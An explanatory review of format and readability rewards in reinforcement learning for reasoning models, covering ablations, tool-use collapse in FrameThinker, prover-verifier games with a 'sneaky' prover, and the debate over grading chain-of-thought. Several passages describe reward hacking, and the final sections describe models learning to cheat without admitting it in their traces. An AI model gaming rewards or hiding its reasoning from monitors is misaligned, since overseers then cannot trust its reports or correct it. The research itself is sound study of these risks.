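A format reward is given for using a required layout, such as tags, an answer box or a tool call that a program can execute. The layout lets the checking program find the final answer. It also separates the trace from the reply, so a developer can show users only the reply. A model that can't yet solve any of the problems may still use the right tags some of the time, so rewarding the tags provides a training signal when rewarding correctness provides none.

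Researchers have tested the format reward by removing it, increasing it and using it alone. Removing it has usually done little harm, because models also learn the format from a correctness reward that only counts answers given in a set place. Heavy penalties for bad formatting have done the clearest damage. Training on a format reward alone has raised mathematics scores considerably, so it is hard to tell how much of a reported gain in reasoning comes from better formatting.

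### Training without a format reward

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), an open-source project that applies reinforcement learning directly to base models, rewards only correct answers. Its program extracts the text between the answer tags and returns 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise, so a correct answer outside the tags earns nothing. With the developers' prompt, the base model already produced well-formatted responses with high probability, and the correctness reward soon reinforced the format. Xiaomi saw much the same with MiMo. The Open-Reasoner-Zero developers also tried more complicated rewards in preliminary experiments and concluded that they were unnecessary and could leave room for reward hacking.

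A correctness reward that also requires the right format works only if the model sometimes produces that format without a separate reward for it. Suppose a model uses the tags in 2% of its responses and, independently, solves 5% of the problems. Only one response in 1,000 would receive a reward, so about 98% of groups of 16 would contain no rewarded response and give the update no direction. A separate format reward would give a direction to about 28% of groups. For a model that already uses the tags 80% of the time, the correctness reward alone is enough.

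In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) left out the format reward when they trained ten base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each model was trained on about 8,000 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose for all ten, by 9 to 22 percentage points. For the weaker models they also simplified the prompt, because complex instructions had often made training unstable.

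One of the ten models, Mistral-v0.1-7B, did develop a readability problem. This older model improved from 5.3% to 18.6%, but the researchers found that many of its responses ran to the length limit and had turned into incoherent text in several languages. They didn't train it with a format reward, so it is unclear whether one would have helped.

### Heavy penalties for bad formatting

In a separate experiment, Zeng and colleagues gave −1 to any response that broke the required format, for example by not putting the final answer in a box. A correct answer without a box therefore scores lower than a wrong answer in one. In a group of four responses where one is right but unboxed, one is wrong and unboxed, and two are wrong but boxed, the correct response ties for the lowest score.

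| Response | Reward, correctness only | Advantage | Reward, with the penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no box | 1 | +1.73 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, no box | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, boxed | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +1 |
| Wrong, boxed | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +1 |

Without the penalty, the update reinforces the one response that solved the problem, provided the checker can find answers outside a box. Adding the penalty makes the update discourage that response and reinforce two wrong ones. The researchers describe this effect when they write that the penalty punishes many correct explorations by models that can't yet follow the format.

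The penalty hurt both models in the comparison. Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training then collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but late in training its accuracy fell and its traces became much shorter. Penalizing correct explorations explains Llama's result better than Qwen's, since a model that nearly always uses the box rarely incurs the penalty. The paper shows both results only as curves.

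*MEM1* (2025) reports a similar experiment on an agent that answers questions by searching over several turns. If the agent misused the tags for its internal state, query or answer, the program ended the turn and applied a penalty of −1. Training converged faster with this rule, but the agent's final exact-match score was 0.466, against 0.709 for a version rewarded only for its final answers. Its peak token use was also lower, averaging 515 instead of 640. The researchers suspect that the agent learned valid syntax early and then explored too little to find better strategies. Ending the turn could also have contributed, because the agent could not recover from a small slip. The researchers did not test the penalty and the early ending separately.

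The details of a format rule can matter as much as the size of the penalty. *PrAg-PO* (2026) describes a rule that allowed fewer than 70 characters after the final boxed answer. The rule was meant to stop the model from adding gibberish after the answer, but it could cause training to collapse early. The paper also reports that adding simple format rewards to the correctness reward often gave the best performance, while complicated conditions could reduce accuracy.

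This more recent finding qualifies the 2025 advice to leave out format rewards. A small bonus for using the box is very different from a penalty as large as the reward for a correct answer. Mistral's format gate falls between the two. It is strict about malformed responses, but the reward for a well-formatted wrong answer is too small to train the model to settle for one instead of continuing to try for a correct answer.

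Developers can also teach the format with supervised examples before reinforcement learning begins. Zeng and colleagues tried this on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, using about 15,000 short worked solutions. The fine-tuned models started well ahead of the model that had skipped this stage but finished below it, and 500 steps of fine-tuning lowered the final result more than 100 did. Xiaomi's lightly fine-tuned model had also started ahead and fallen behind. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, though, the examples taught the models to write short solutions as well as to follow the format, and the shortness may explain most of the lower final performance.

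### A video model that stopped using its tools

Format rewards can also discourage useful behavior that risks formatting errors. In *FrameThinker*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long videos. The model first sees a few frames from across the video. It can then request frames from a particular stretch, look up the frame number for a given time, or give its answer. Each action must follow a set syntax.

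The researchers initially included a format reward about as large as the reward for a correct answer. The model soon learned to answer at once, even with a guess, because this was a safe way to earn the format reward, while requesting more frames risked a syntax error and a reward of zero.

As a hypothetical example of how strong this incentive can be, suppose the model is right 30% of the time when it answers at once and 45% when it looks at more frames first, but makes a syntax error in 20% of attempts that use tools.

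| Strategy | Expected reward, correctness only | Expected reward, plus 1 for format |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| Look at more frames | 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36 | 0.8 × 1.45 = 1.16 |

When only correctness is rewarded, looking at more frames raises the expected reward as long as the error rate is below 33%. Adding the format reward lowers that threshold to about 10%. A model that is still learning the syntax could therefore stop using its tools before it becomes good enough at using them.

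In the ablation, the version with the format reward used fewer and fewer actions early in training. The paper plots this decline but doesn't report that version's accuracy, so it's unclear whether the decline hurt performance. The researchers dropped the format reward from the final recipe. The model still has a reason to learn the syntax, because a malformed action ends the attempt and forfeits any reward for a correct answer.

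Rewarding tool use directly caused a different failure. When the model earned a bonus for every action regardless of its answer, it sometimes repeated the same simple action in a loop, and its reasoning collapsed into repetitive text. Giving the bonus only for correct answers stopped the collapse. The model could still earn it with actions that contradicted its own reasoning, such as requesting a different stretch of video from the one it had decided on. He and colleagues therefore added a program that gives such attempts a reward of zero.

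### Changing the weights during training

If format is easy to learn and correctness is hard, a developer might emphasize format at first and correctness later. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models that call software tools. Its format reward checks that the reasoning, tool calls and reply appear in the right order. Its correctness reward compares each call with a reference call and gives partial credit for the tool's name, parameter names and parameter values.

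The standard version of the reward gives 0 or 1 for format and from −3 to 3 for correctness. Earlier recipes, including *Logic-RL*, also gave correctness more weight. Qian and colleagues think this helps prevent a model from learning the format without learning the task. They compared the standard version with three alternatives on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a test of tool use.

| Weighting | Format | Correctness | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 3B | Llama 3.2, 3B |
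|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, standard | 0 to 1 | −3 to 3 | 46.2% | 53.0% | 44.1% |
| Fixed, equal maximum | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 39.5% | 51.8% | 42.5% |
| Abrupt change after 30 steps | 0 to 1, then 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 1, then −3 to 3 | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.3% |
| Gradual change | −2 to 2, narrowing to −1 to 1 | −2 to 2, widening to −3 to 3 | 45.7% | 53.8% | 46.9% |

The gradual schedule scored highest on two of the three models, and the abrupt one scored lowest on all three. Qian and colleagues conclude that correctness should outweigh format and that the emphasis should change smoothly.

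The ranges in the table support the second conclusion better than the first. Under the standard weights, the range for format is a sixth as wide as the range for correctness. Under the gradual schedule, it starts equally wide and never falls below a third. If the published formula is accurate, the schedule that did best on two models gave format more weight throughout training than the standard version did. (The formula may contain an error, because the text describes the format reward as returning to its original scale, which was 0 to 1.)

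The largest drop in the table comes from the 1.5-billion-parameter model's failure to recognize when none of the available tools suited the request. Its score for this fell from 56.4% to 16.4% when it trained with equal maximums, though it still wrote correct calls on the leaderboard's main syntax test about 78% of the time, as before. With the abrupt schedule, the score fell to 10.6%. Grading correct calls more coarsely, a change unrelated to format, also lowered it to between 12% and 25%. This small model apparently loses the skill under many changes to the reward, so the drop is weak evidence about format in particular. The differences on the two larger models are mostly between 1 and 3 points, and the paper gives only one score for each setting.

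### Updates when every answer is wrong

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, give unusually direct evidence of what a format reward does before a model can solve anything. They trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on pictures of labelled points. A typical question asks for the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate. The researchers call this task discovery, because the model has to find the right point before reading off a value. Half the reward is for a correct answer and half for putting the answer in exactly one pair of tags.

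In a control experiment, every training image was replaced with a plain gray canvas. The questions and rewards stayed the same, but the model could be right only by luck. Each group contains five responses to the same discovery question. The table gives the share of groups in which the answers or the rewards differed, and the ranges cover three training runs.

| Share of discovery groups | Real images | Gray canvases |
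|---|---|---|
| Both right and wrong answers, step 1 | 58–67% | 2–5% |
| Any difference in reward, step 1 | 80–84% | 61–64% |
| Both right and wrong answers, average of steps 1–5 | 63–66% | 2–3% |
| Any difference in reward, average of steps 1–5 | 69–72% | 26–28% |

At the first step, more than 60% of the gray-canvas groups still produced an update, although almost none contained a correct answer. Rewards differed within these groups because some responses passed the format check and others failed. About 87% of responses passed at the start, so if responses fail independently, about half of all groups of five will contain at least one pass and one failure.

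In a typical group of this kind, all five responses are wrong, but four are correctly tagged and one is badly tagged. The four each receive a reward of 0.5 and the fifth receives 0, which standard GRPO turns into advantages of +0.5 and −2. The update discourages the bad tagging but also makes the other four wrong answers more likely.

By step 30, the format reward provided almost no further signal because at least 99.9% of responses passed the check, while only 2% to 5% of answers were correct. The total reward had risen from about 0.44 to 0.52, so a developer watching only that number would have seen steady improvement. When Ye and colleagues tested the models with real images, those trained on gray canvases had lost an average of 3 points on discovery, while those trained on real images had gained 32. The format reward had continued to produce updates without teaching the model anything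 useful about the task.

The experiment compares kinds of images under the same reward, so it doesn't show what would happen without the format term. With real images, most groups contained both right and wrong answers from the start. Over the first five steps, the format reward raised the share of groups with a usable signal by only 5 to 6 percentage points. A format reward therefore seems to matter little when a model can already solve some of the problems. When the model can solve none, the format reward gets training started, but progress on the task still depends on correct answers appearing before the format signal disappears.

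### A format reward and nothing else

The gray-canvas models could not have known the answers. On ordinary mathematics problems, however, a format reward alone can greatly raise accuracy, because a model may know how to solve a problem but put its answer in the wrong place.

*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) compares GRPO with only a format reward to GRPO with a correctness reward. For the first 15 steps, the two runs improved almost equally on both mathematics benchmarks. The researchers attribute about 85% of the improvement in this phase to learning how to present solutions. After that, the format-only run barely improved through step 100, while the correctness-reward run continued to improve.

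*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports a similar test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics. Training with a format reward alone improved scores significantly. The results were nearly the same with one problem as with 1,200, which makes sense because the reward doesn't depend on what the problem asks. Rewarding correct answers to a single problem raised scores further, beating the format reward by 7.4 points on MATH500 and by 5.8 points on average across the benchmarks. Rewarding correct answers to all 1,200 problems fixed the format completely, but the model's test scores were about the same as when it was rewarded for correct answers to one problem.

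The effect can be large on bigger models too. According to *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), an earlier experiment rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B only for producing an answer box, and its accuracy on MATH500 rose by 13.8 points, about half the gain from rewarding correct answers.

This doesn't mean that half of what the model learned from the correctness reward was formatting. Ye and colleagues cite *Spurious Rewards*, which found that some Qwen models improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random or favour incorrect answers. Something about the training evidently helps these models regardless of what it rewards, so it would help in a format-only run too. Most of the evidence on format-only rewards comes from Qwen models, and the effect may be larger or smaller in others.

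### Separating reasoning gains from format gains

A benchmark score depends on whether the model solves the problem and also on whether the scoring program can read the answer. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems but puts its answer in the required box in only 70% of its responses. If the two are independent, its score is

$$0.60 \times 0.70 = 0.42$$

If training only teaches the model to use the box every time, its score rises from 42% to 60%, an 18-point gain with no improvement in mathematics. If the model also improves at mathematics and solves 66% of the problems instead of 60%, its score rises to 66%. A reader who saw only the scores before and after training would credit training with a 24-point gain in reasoning, when the true gain is 6 points.

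The result changes a good deal if we drop the assumption of independence. A model might leave out the box mainly when it runs out of space before finishing. Most of the unboxed answers would then have been wrong anyway, so learning to use the box would add little. It would add more if the model left out the box on easy problems, where it states the answer in a sentence. With the same rates of 60% and 70%, the starting score could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, so learning to use the box could add between 0 and 30 points.

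The most direct remedy is to score each response twice, with a strict program that accepts only the required format and a lenient one that looks for the answer anywhere. In the example, the lenient score would rise from 60% to 66%. *Same Answer, New Box* summarizes a 2026 study that used both scores and tracked a model's internal features during reinforcement learning. Strict accuracy rose far more than lenient accuracy, and the features that training strengthened most were related to formatting, such as the markers around an answer. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), cited in the same paper, found that changing the program that extracts the answer affected the score only for responses that had no final answer line or had one that contradicted their reasoning. The choice of program should therefore matter much less once a model reliably ends with a clear answer.

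Researchers can also use a model trained only with a format reward as a baseline. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) does this for RENT, a method that rewards a model for being confident in its answers without checking whether they are right. RENT generally scored higher than this baseline, so better formatting can't explain all of its gain.

Ye and colleagues checked how much of a gain came from questions on which the untrained model had given no readable answer. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on geometry problems with a correctness reward only and tested it on 601 questions. Accuracy rose by 23.8 points on the full set and by 20.0 points on the 497 questions that the untrained model had answered readably. By these figures, those 497 questions account for about 70% of the additional correct answers. Learning to state an answer could explain roughly the other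 30%, or perhaps less, since some of the remaining questions may also have needed better reasoning. The researchers caution that this split doesn't measure how much of the gain is due to format. A program can also misread an answer that it finds.

Scores over repeated attempts also help show whether formatting explains a gain. The common measure pass@*k* is the share of problems a model gets right at least once in *k* attempts. Even a model that boxes only 30% of its answers would box at least one of eight correct attempts about 94% of the time, so poor formatting lowers this score much less than it lowers the single-attempt score. When Zeng and colleagues compared the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model before and after training on two sets of competition problems, the trained version stayed 13 to 30 points ahead for values of *k* up to 128. Formatting could explain that gap only if the base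 model almost never gave its answer in a form the program could read. But Yue and colleagues (2025), whom *Same Answer, New Box* also cites, found that base models overtook the trained ones given many attempts, and concluded that current RLVR does not produce fundamentally new reasoning. Their results suggest that much of the single-attempt gain comes from more reliably giving answers the base model could already reach, and better formatting may be part of that.

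The risk of confusion is greatest when researchers compare a trained model with its base model, because the base model may never have learned where to put the answer. Comparisons between two trained models, such as one with a language reward and one without, are safer as long as both models put their answers in the right place equally often. Few of the language experiments report how often the models did so.

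## Rewarding readable reasoning beyond choice of language

A response can use the right tags, stay in the right language and still be impossible to follow. Readability, which many researchers call legibility, is how well a reader can follow the reasoning steps. The reader may be a person or another model that grades the text.

Readability is separate from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model calculates 12 times 15 by explaining in plain Spanish that 12 times 10 is 120, 12 times 5 is 60, and the two add up to 180. This trace is readable, but it is unfaithful if the model had memorized the product and would have answered 180 whatever it wrote first. A trace can also be faithful but unreadable, if the model works through a problem in fragments that nobody else can interpret.

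*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tested faithfulness by cutting reasoning traces short or inserting errors and checking whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after a number in its trace is changed, it probably wasn't relying on that step, though it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. The paper found that models relied on their traces more in other languages than in English, and that larger models relied on them less.

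In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a solution legible if a reader can check whether it is correct, regardless of how the model arrived at it. A reward for readability therefore can't be expected to make a trace faithful.

### Readable examples and a summary for the user

DeepSeek addressed readability mainly through the examples it trained R1 to imitate. According to its January 2025 report, human annotators revised some of the cold-start traces, and the developers filtered out responses that were hard to read. Each cold-start example ended with a summary for the user. When DeepSeek later collected traces for another round of supervised training, it discarded those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

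The summary also let DeepSeek grade helpfulness without the trace, which the company said would limit interference with the reasoning. Its safety grader assessed the whole response, including the trace, so R1's training included a reward that depended on the trace's content.

Hiding the trace from a grader doesn't completely shield it from the grader's influence, because GRPO reinforces the whole response. If traces of a certain kind tend to come before summaries that the grader scores highly, the model will write more of them.

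### A reward for explaining the answer to students

PhysicsWallah, an Indian education company, rewarded the explanation itself. *Aryabhata 2* (Rastogi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes training OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to answer questions from Indian entrance exams. With a reward for accuracy alone, the model often finished its reasoning and gave the right answer but explained it too briefly for a student. At other times it reasoned at great length or got stuck in loops.

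The developers therefore multiplied accuracy by two scores:

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} \times S_{\text{length}} \times S_{\text{ratio}}$$

The length score depends on the number of characters after the end of the trace. It is 0 below 100 characters, 0.6 from 100, 0.8 from 250 and 1 from 500. The ratio score depends on ρ, the explanation's share of all the characters in the response:

$$S_{\text{ratio}} = \begin{cases} \rho/0.3 & \text{if } \rho < 0.3 \\ 1 & \text{if } 0.3 \le \rho \le 0.7 \\ (1-\rho)/0.3 & \text{if } \rho > 0.7 \end{cases}$$

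A correct response with a 4,000-character trace and a 300-character explanation gets a reward of about 0.19. If the trace is 1,400 characters and the explanation is 600, it gets the maximum reward of 1. A wrong answer gets 0, no matter how well the model explains it.

The ratio score penalizes long reasoning. If the explanation has 1,000 characters, lengthening the trace from 2,000 to 4,000 cuts the reward for a right answer by a third. The extra reasoning then increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than half, for example from 50% to above 75%. The model could also avoid the cut by lengthening the explanation to about 1,700 characters, and the formula would reward padding as much as useful detail.

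The table compares the trained model with the one it started from. JEE and NEET are entrance exams for engineering and medical colleges.

| Test | GPT-OSS-20B | Aryabhata 2 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEE Main 2025 | 79.3% | 87.8% | +8.5 |
| JEE Main, January 2026 | 92.5% | 93.0% | +0.5 |
| JEE Advanced 2025 | 77.4% | 86.5% | +9.1 |
| NEET 2025 | 81.3% | 84.7% | +3.3 |
| Average of the four exams | 83.0% | 89.0% | +6.0 |
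| Average of five other benchmarks | 85.0% | 87.6% | +2.7 |

Average output on the exams fell from 5,293 tokens to 2,102. Rastogi and colleagues report the highest average score of any open model they tested, but they weight each exam by its number of questions, and 62% of the questions come from JEE Main 2025. If each exam counted equally, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B would have the higher average, at 89.7% against 88.0%.

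These results show that a model can improve while training under such a reward, but not that the reward caused the improvement. The model also trained for about 6,000 steps on exam questions, and Rastogi and colleagues report no run without the two scores. The ratio score would encourage the shorter output, though the 4,000-token limit on responses during training may also have contributed. The paper's results cover accuracy and length, so we don't know whether students found the explanations clearer.

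### Solutions that a weaker model can check

In 2024, before the release of R1, OpenAI trained models for a kind of readability more demanding than consistent language. Kirchner and colleagues first trained a GPT-4-family model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People given 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimized ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

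To prevent this, the researchers alternated between training two models. A verifier learned to predict whether solutions were correct. A larger model, the prover, with about a thousand times the verifier's pretraining compute, then wrote solutions in one of two roles. The helpful role rewarded it for correct solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct, and the "sneaky" role rewarded it for wrong solutions that the verifier rated the same way. The verifier's next round of training included those wrong solutions, so that the same trick would not keep working.

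Without the sneaky role, the prover could have raised its score by finding flaws in a fixed verifier. The alternation protects against this kind of reward hacking, and a readability reward based on an ordinary grader lacks that protection.

By the end of training, people could check the helpful prover's solutions as easily as those of the model before reinforcement learning. But the prover's accuracy rose only about half as much as it did with the correctness reward alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

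Some of that tax may come from the particular method. The reward that worked best put convincing the verifier ahead of being right. If *v* is the verifier's score minus the average for the batch, the helpful prover's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } v > 0 \text{ and the answer is right} \\ -v & \text{if } v > 0 \text{ and the answer is wrong} \\ -1 & \text{if } v \le 0 \end{cases}$$

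A right answer with a below-average score earns −1, while a wrong answer that scores 0.5 above average earns −0.5. A version that put correctness first made training worse. The two roles shared one network, which the researchers suspect lowered the helpful prover's accuracy late in each round.

The verifier's size also mattered. With a verifier that had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak, hard-to-read solutions. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were still hard to read. The researchers could not rule out poor training settings as the cause in either case.

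Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a model could avoid the legibility tax by keeping its reasoning separate from its proof of correctness. A 2026 follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, proposes a version of this in which one model learns only to solve problems and a second, called a translator, learns to rewrite the solutions in a form that a weaker model can check. The solver never has to give up accuracy for clarity. But the reader sees the translator's account, which may be a sound proof without resembling how the solver found the answer.

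### Measuring whether a trace is readable

Most measurements of readability rely on ratings from another model. In *CLORE* (2026), three commercial models estimate what percentage of a mathematics response is illegible or irrelevant to the task, and the researchers average their estimates. The instructions list corrupted text, unexplained symbols, garbled multilingual passages and steps that no one could interpret. They also state that a response with a correct answer may contain illegible reasoning.

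How a model is hosted can affect legibility scores more than its training. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated an earlier experiment on R1's reasoning traces. In both runs, R1 answered 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, without seeing the answer choices, and GPT-4o scored how illegible the traces were. The runs differed mainly in which company hosted the model.

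| Measure | Earlier run, hosted by Targon | Re-run, hosted by Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace in the re-run scored above 5, and nostalgebraist judged none of them meaningfully illegible. The earlier run's lower accuracy suggests that Targon's copy of R1 was faulty. The researcher who ran the earlier experiment called this convincing in a reply, and added that the grader had also given high illegibility scores to some traces that were merely hard to follow.

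Nostalgebraist also looked at whether the garbled text had helped the model. On questions whose traces had averaged 7 or more in the earlier run, 78% of that run's answers were wrong, compared with 48% in the re-run. Choosing the questions by their bad traces probably exaggerates the gap, since some would have improved on any second attempt. The comparison shows only that the garbled traces worked less well than readable ones from a properly working copy of R1. As the earlier author pointed out, they could still have worked better than no reasoning.

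In a comment on *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought*, a reader hypothesizes that models might first produce gibberish by accident and only gradually learn to use it. This could explain why removing the gibberish did no harm in one experiment but lowered accuracy in another.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measure readability by whether a trace helps a weaker reader. They give a small model the first part of a trace, let it continue, and record whether it reaches the right answer. If μ(*x*) is the small models' average accuracy after reading the first *x* percent, the main measure is the average over all the lengths tested:

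$$\text{transfer utility} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mu(x)$$

For example, if the small model's accuracy is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% after each quarter of the trace, transfer utility is 50%. A trace that gives the small model no help until it states the answer at the end would score badly.

Roytburg and colleagues tested about 84,000 traces from 12 open models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but ranked 11th for transfer utility. Its smaller relative GPT-OSS-20B, the starting point for Aryabhata 2, ranked ninth. The paper concludes that the strongest models' traces help weaker models least, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1, which were third and fourth in accuracy, ranked first and third for transfer utility. The paper reports a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, but the 12 models' overall ranks give a correlation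 of only about −0.17, which could easily be chance.

Brevity and helpfulness conflict more clearly. Traces from R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking were long and repetitive but greatly helped the small models. Magistral Small wrote short traces with little backtracking and ranked last in transfer utility. A reward that penalizes length or repetition could therefore make a trace look tidier while removing steps that a weaker reader needs. Scores from open reward models did not reliably track transfer utility, so a developer cannot assume that an off-the-shelf reward model will favor helpful traces.

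Roytburg and colleagues used only problems that all the large models had solved, so their measure covers following correct reasoning but not spotting mistakes, which a reviewer also needs to do. They found some evidence that transfer utility predicts how well weak models check mathematics and logic, but the link was weaker for questions that depend on facts.

### The dispute over scoring the trace

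One argument for rewarding readable traces is that people read them. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* suggests that users are very likely to prefer reasoning in the language of their question. Another argument is that reviewers, whether people or weaker models, can't find an error in text they can't follow. Kirchner and colleagues compare this to courts, which have to publish clear opinions so that others can check their decisions.

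Critics reply that rewarding how reasoning looks can make it less informative. Suppose a model writes in its trace that it will cheat on a test. A grader that reads the trace may give it a low score. The model can raise that score by no longer cheating, or by cheating without mentioning it. If hiding the cheating is easier to learn, the trace becomes more pleasant to read but less useful to a reviewer.

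In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines for the safety documents it thinks developers should prepare before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. According to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines advise that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models do not learn to evade monitoring of it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explained that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that does not, and that the company measures this property during training.

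Keeping graders away from the trace has proved difficult. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticizes Anthropic for several lapses. In the most recent, a technical error exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training, and the same error affected two earlier models. Exposure alone doesn't show that the traces became less informative, or by how much.

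A commenter on nostalgebraist's post doubts that the trace is worth protecting, arguing that researchers put far too much effort into monitoring traces and that garbled text is harmless drift with a structure people could learn. This argument gives no reason to reward readable traces either.

The two sides conflict less if users and reviewers read different texts. Several companies already show users only a summary of the trace, which is why Roytburg and colleagues excluded those companies' models. A developer could reward a clear summary, as DeepSeek did, or a full explanation, as PhysicsWallah did, and leave the trace for reviewers. Reviewers may then have to work with an untidy trace, and users who want to see the actual reasoning would be unable to.

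### Does a language detector raise the same concern?

A language detector scores only the language of a trace, so it would give the same score to a Spanish trace that admits to cheating and to one that hides it. Taken literally, OpenAI's advice would still rule out the detector, because the detector is an automated grader with access to the trace. But the reason behind the advice applies to it much less directly.

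The table compares what would happen under several scores if a trace contained the sentence "I can't solve this, so I'll guess." The entries are inferred from how each score works, not from experiments.

| Score | What it depends on | Would removing the sentence raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tag check | Position of the tags | No |
| Language detector | Language of the words | Only if the sentence is in the wrong language |
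| Aryabhata 2's ratio score | Number of characters | Only if the trace is too long, and any other sentence of that length would do as well |
| M-Thinker's alignment score | Agreement with an English trace | Possibly, if the judge sees it as a departure |
| A judge using *CLORE*'s instructions | Legibility and relevance | Probably, because the sentence doesn't help solve the problem |

*CLORE* uses its instructions to measure traces. If a developer turned them into a reward, the penalty for irrelevant text could unintentionally remove the honest remarks that a reviewer most wants to see.

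A language reward could still make traces less informative indirectly. If a model reasons better in English but must write in Thai, it might do more of its reasoning internally and rely little on the Thai text. The finding that models rely on their traces more in languages other than English counts against this, but those models were prompted to use a language by instructions or opening words, and had not trained under a language reward. A trace can also pass as Thai without being readable to someone who knows only Thai, as the mixed-language trace did.

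The training comparisons in Ukrainian, German and other languages measured accuracy and consistency, so they can't show whether a language reward affects how faithfully traces reflect the reasoning behind the answers. Researchers could train the same model with and without the reward, then insert errors into both sets of traces to see whether the answers still depend on the traces. They could also put a hint in the question and count how often each model mentions using it. If the model trained with the reward used the hint as often but mentioned it less, the concern about graders would extend to language detectors.
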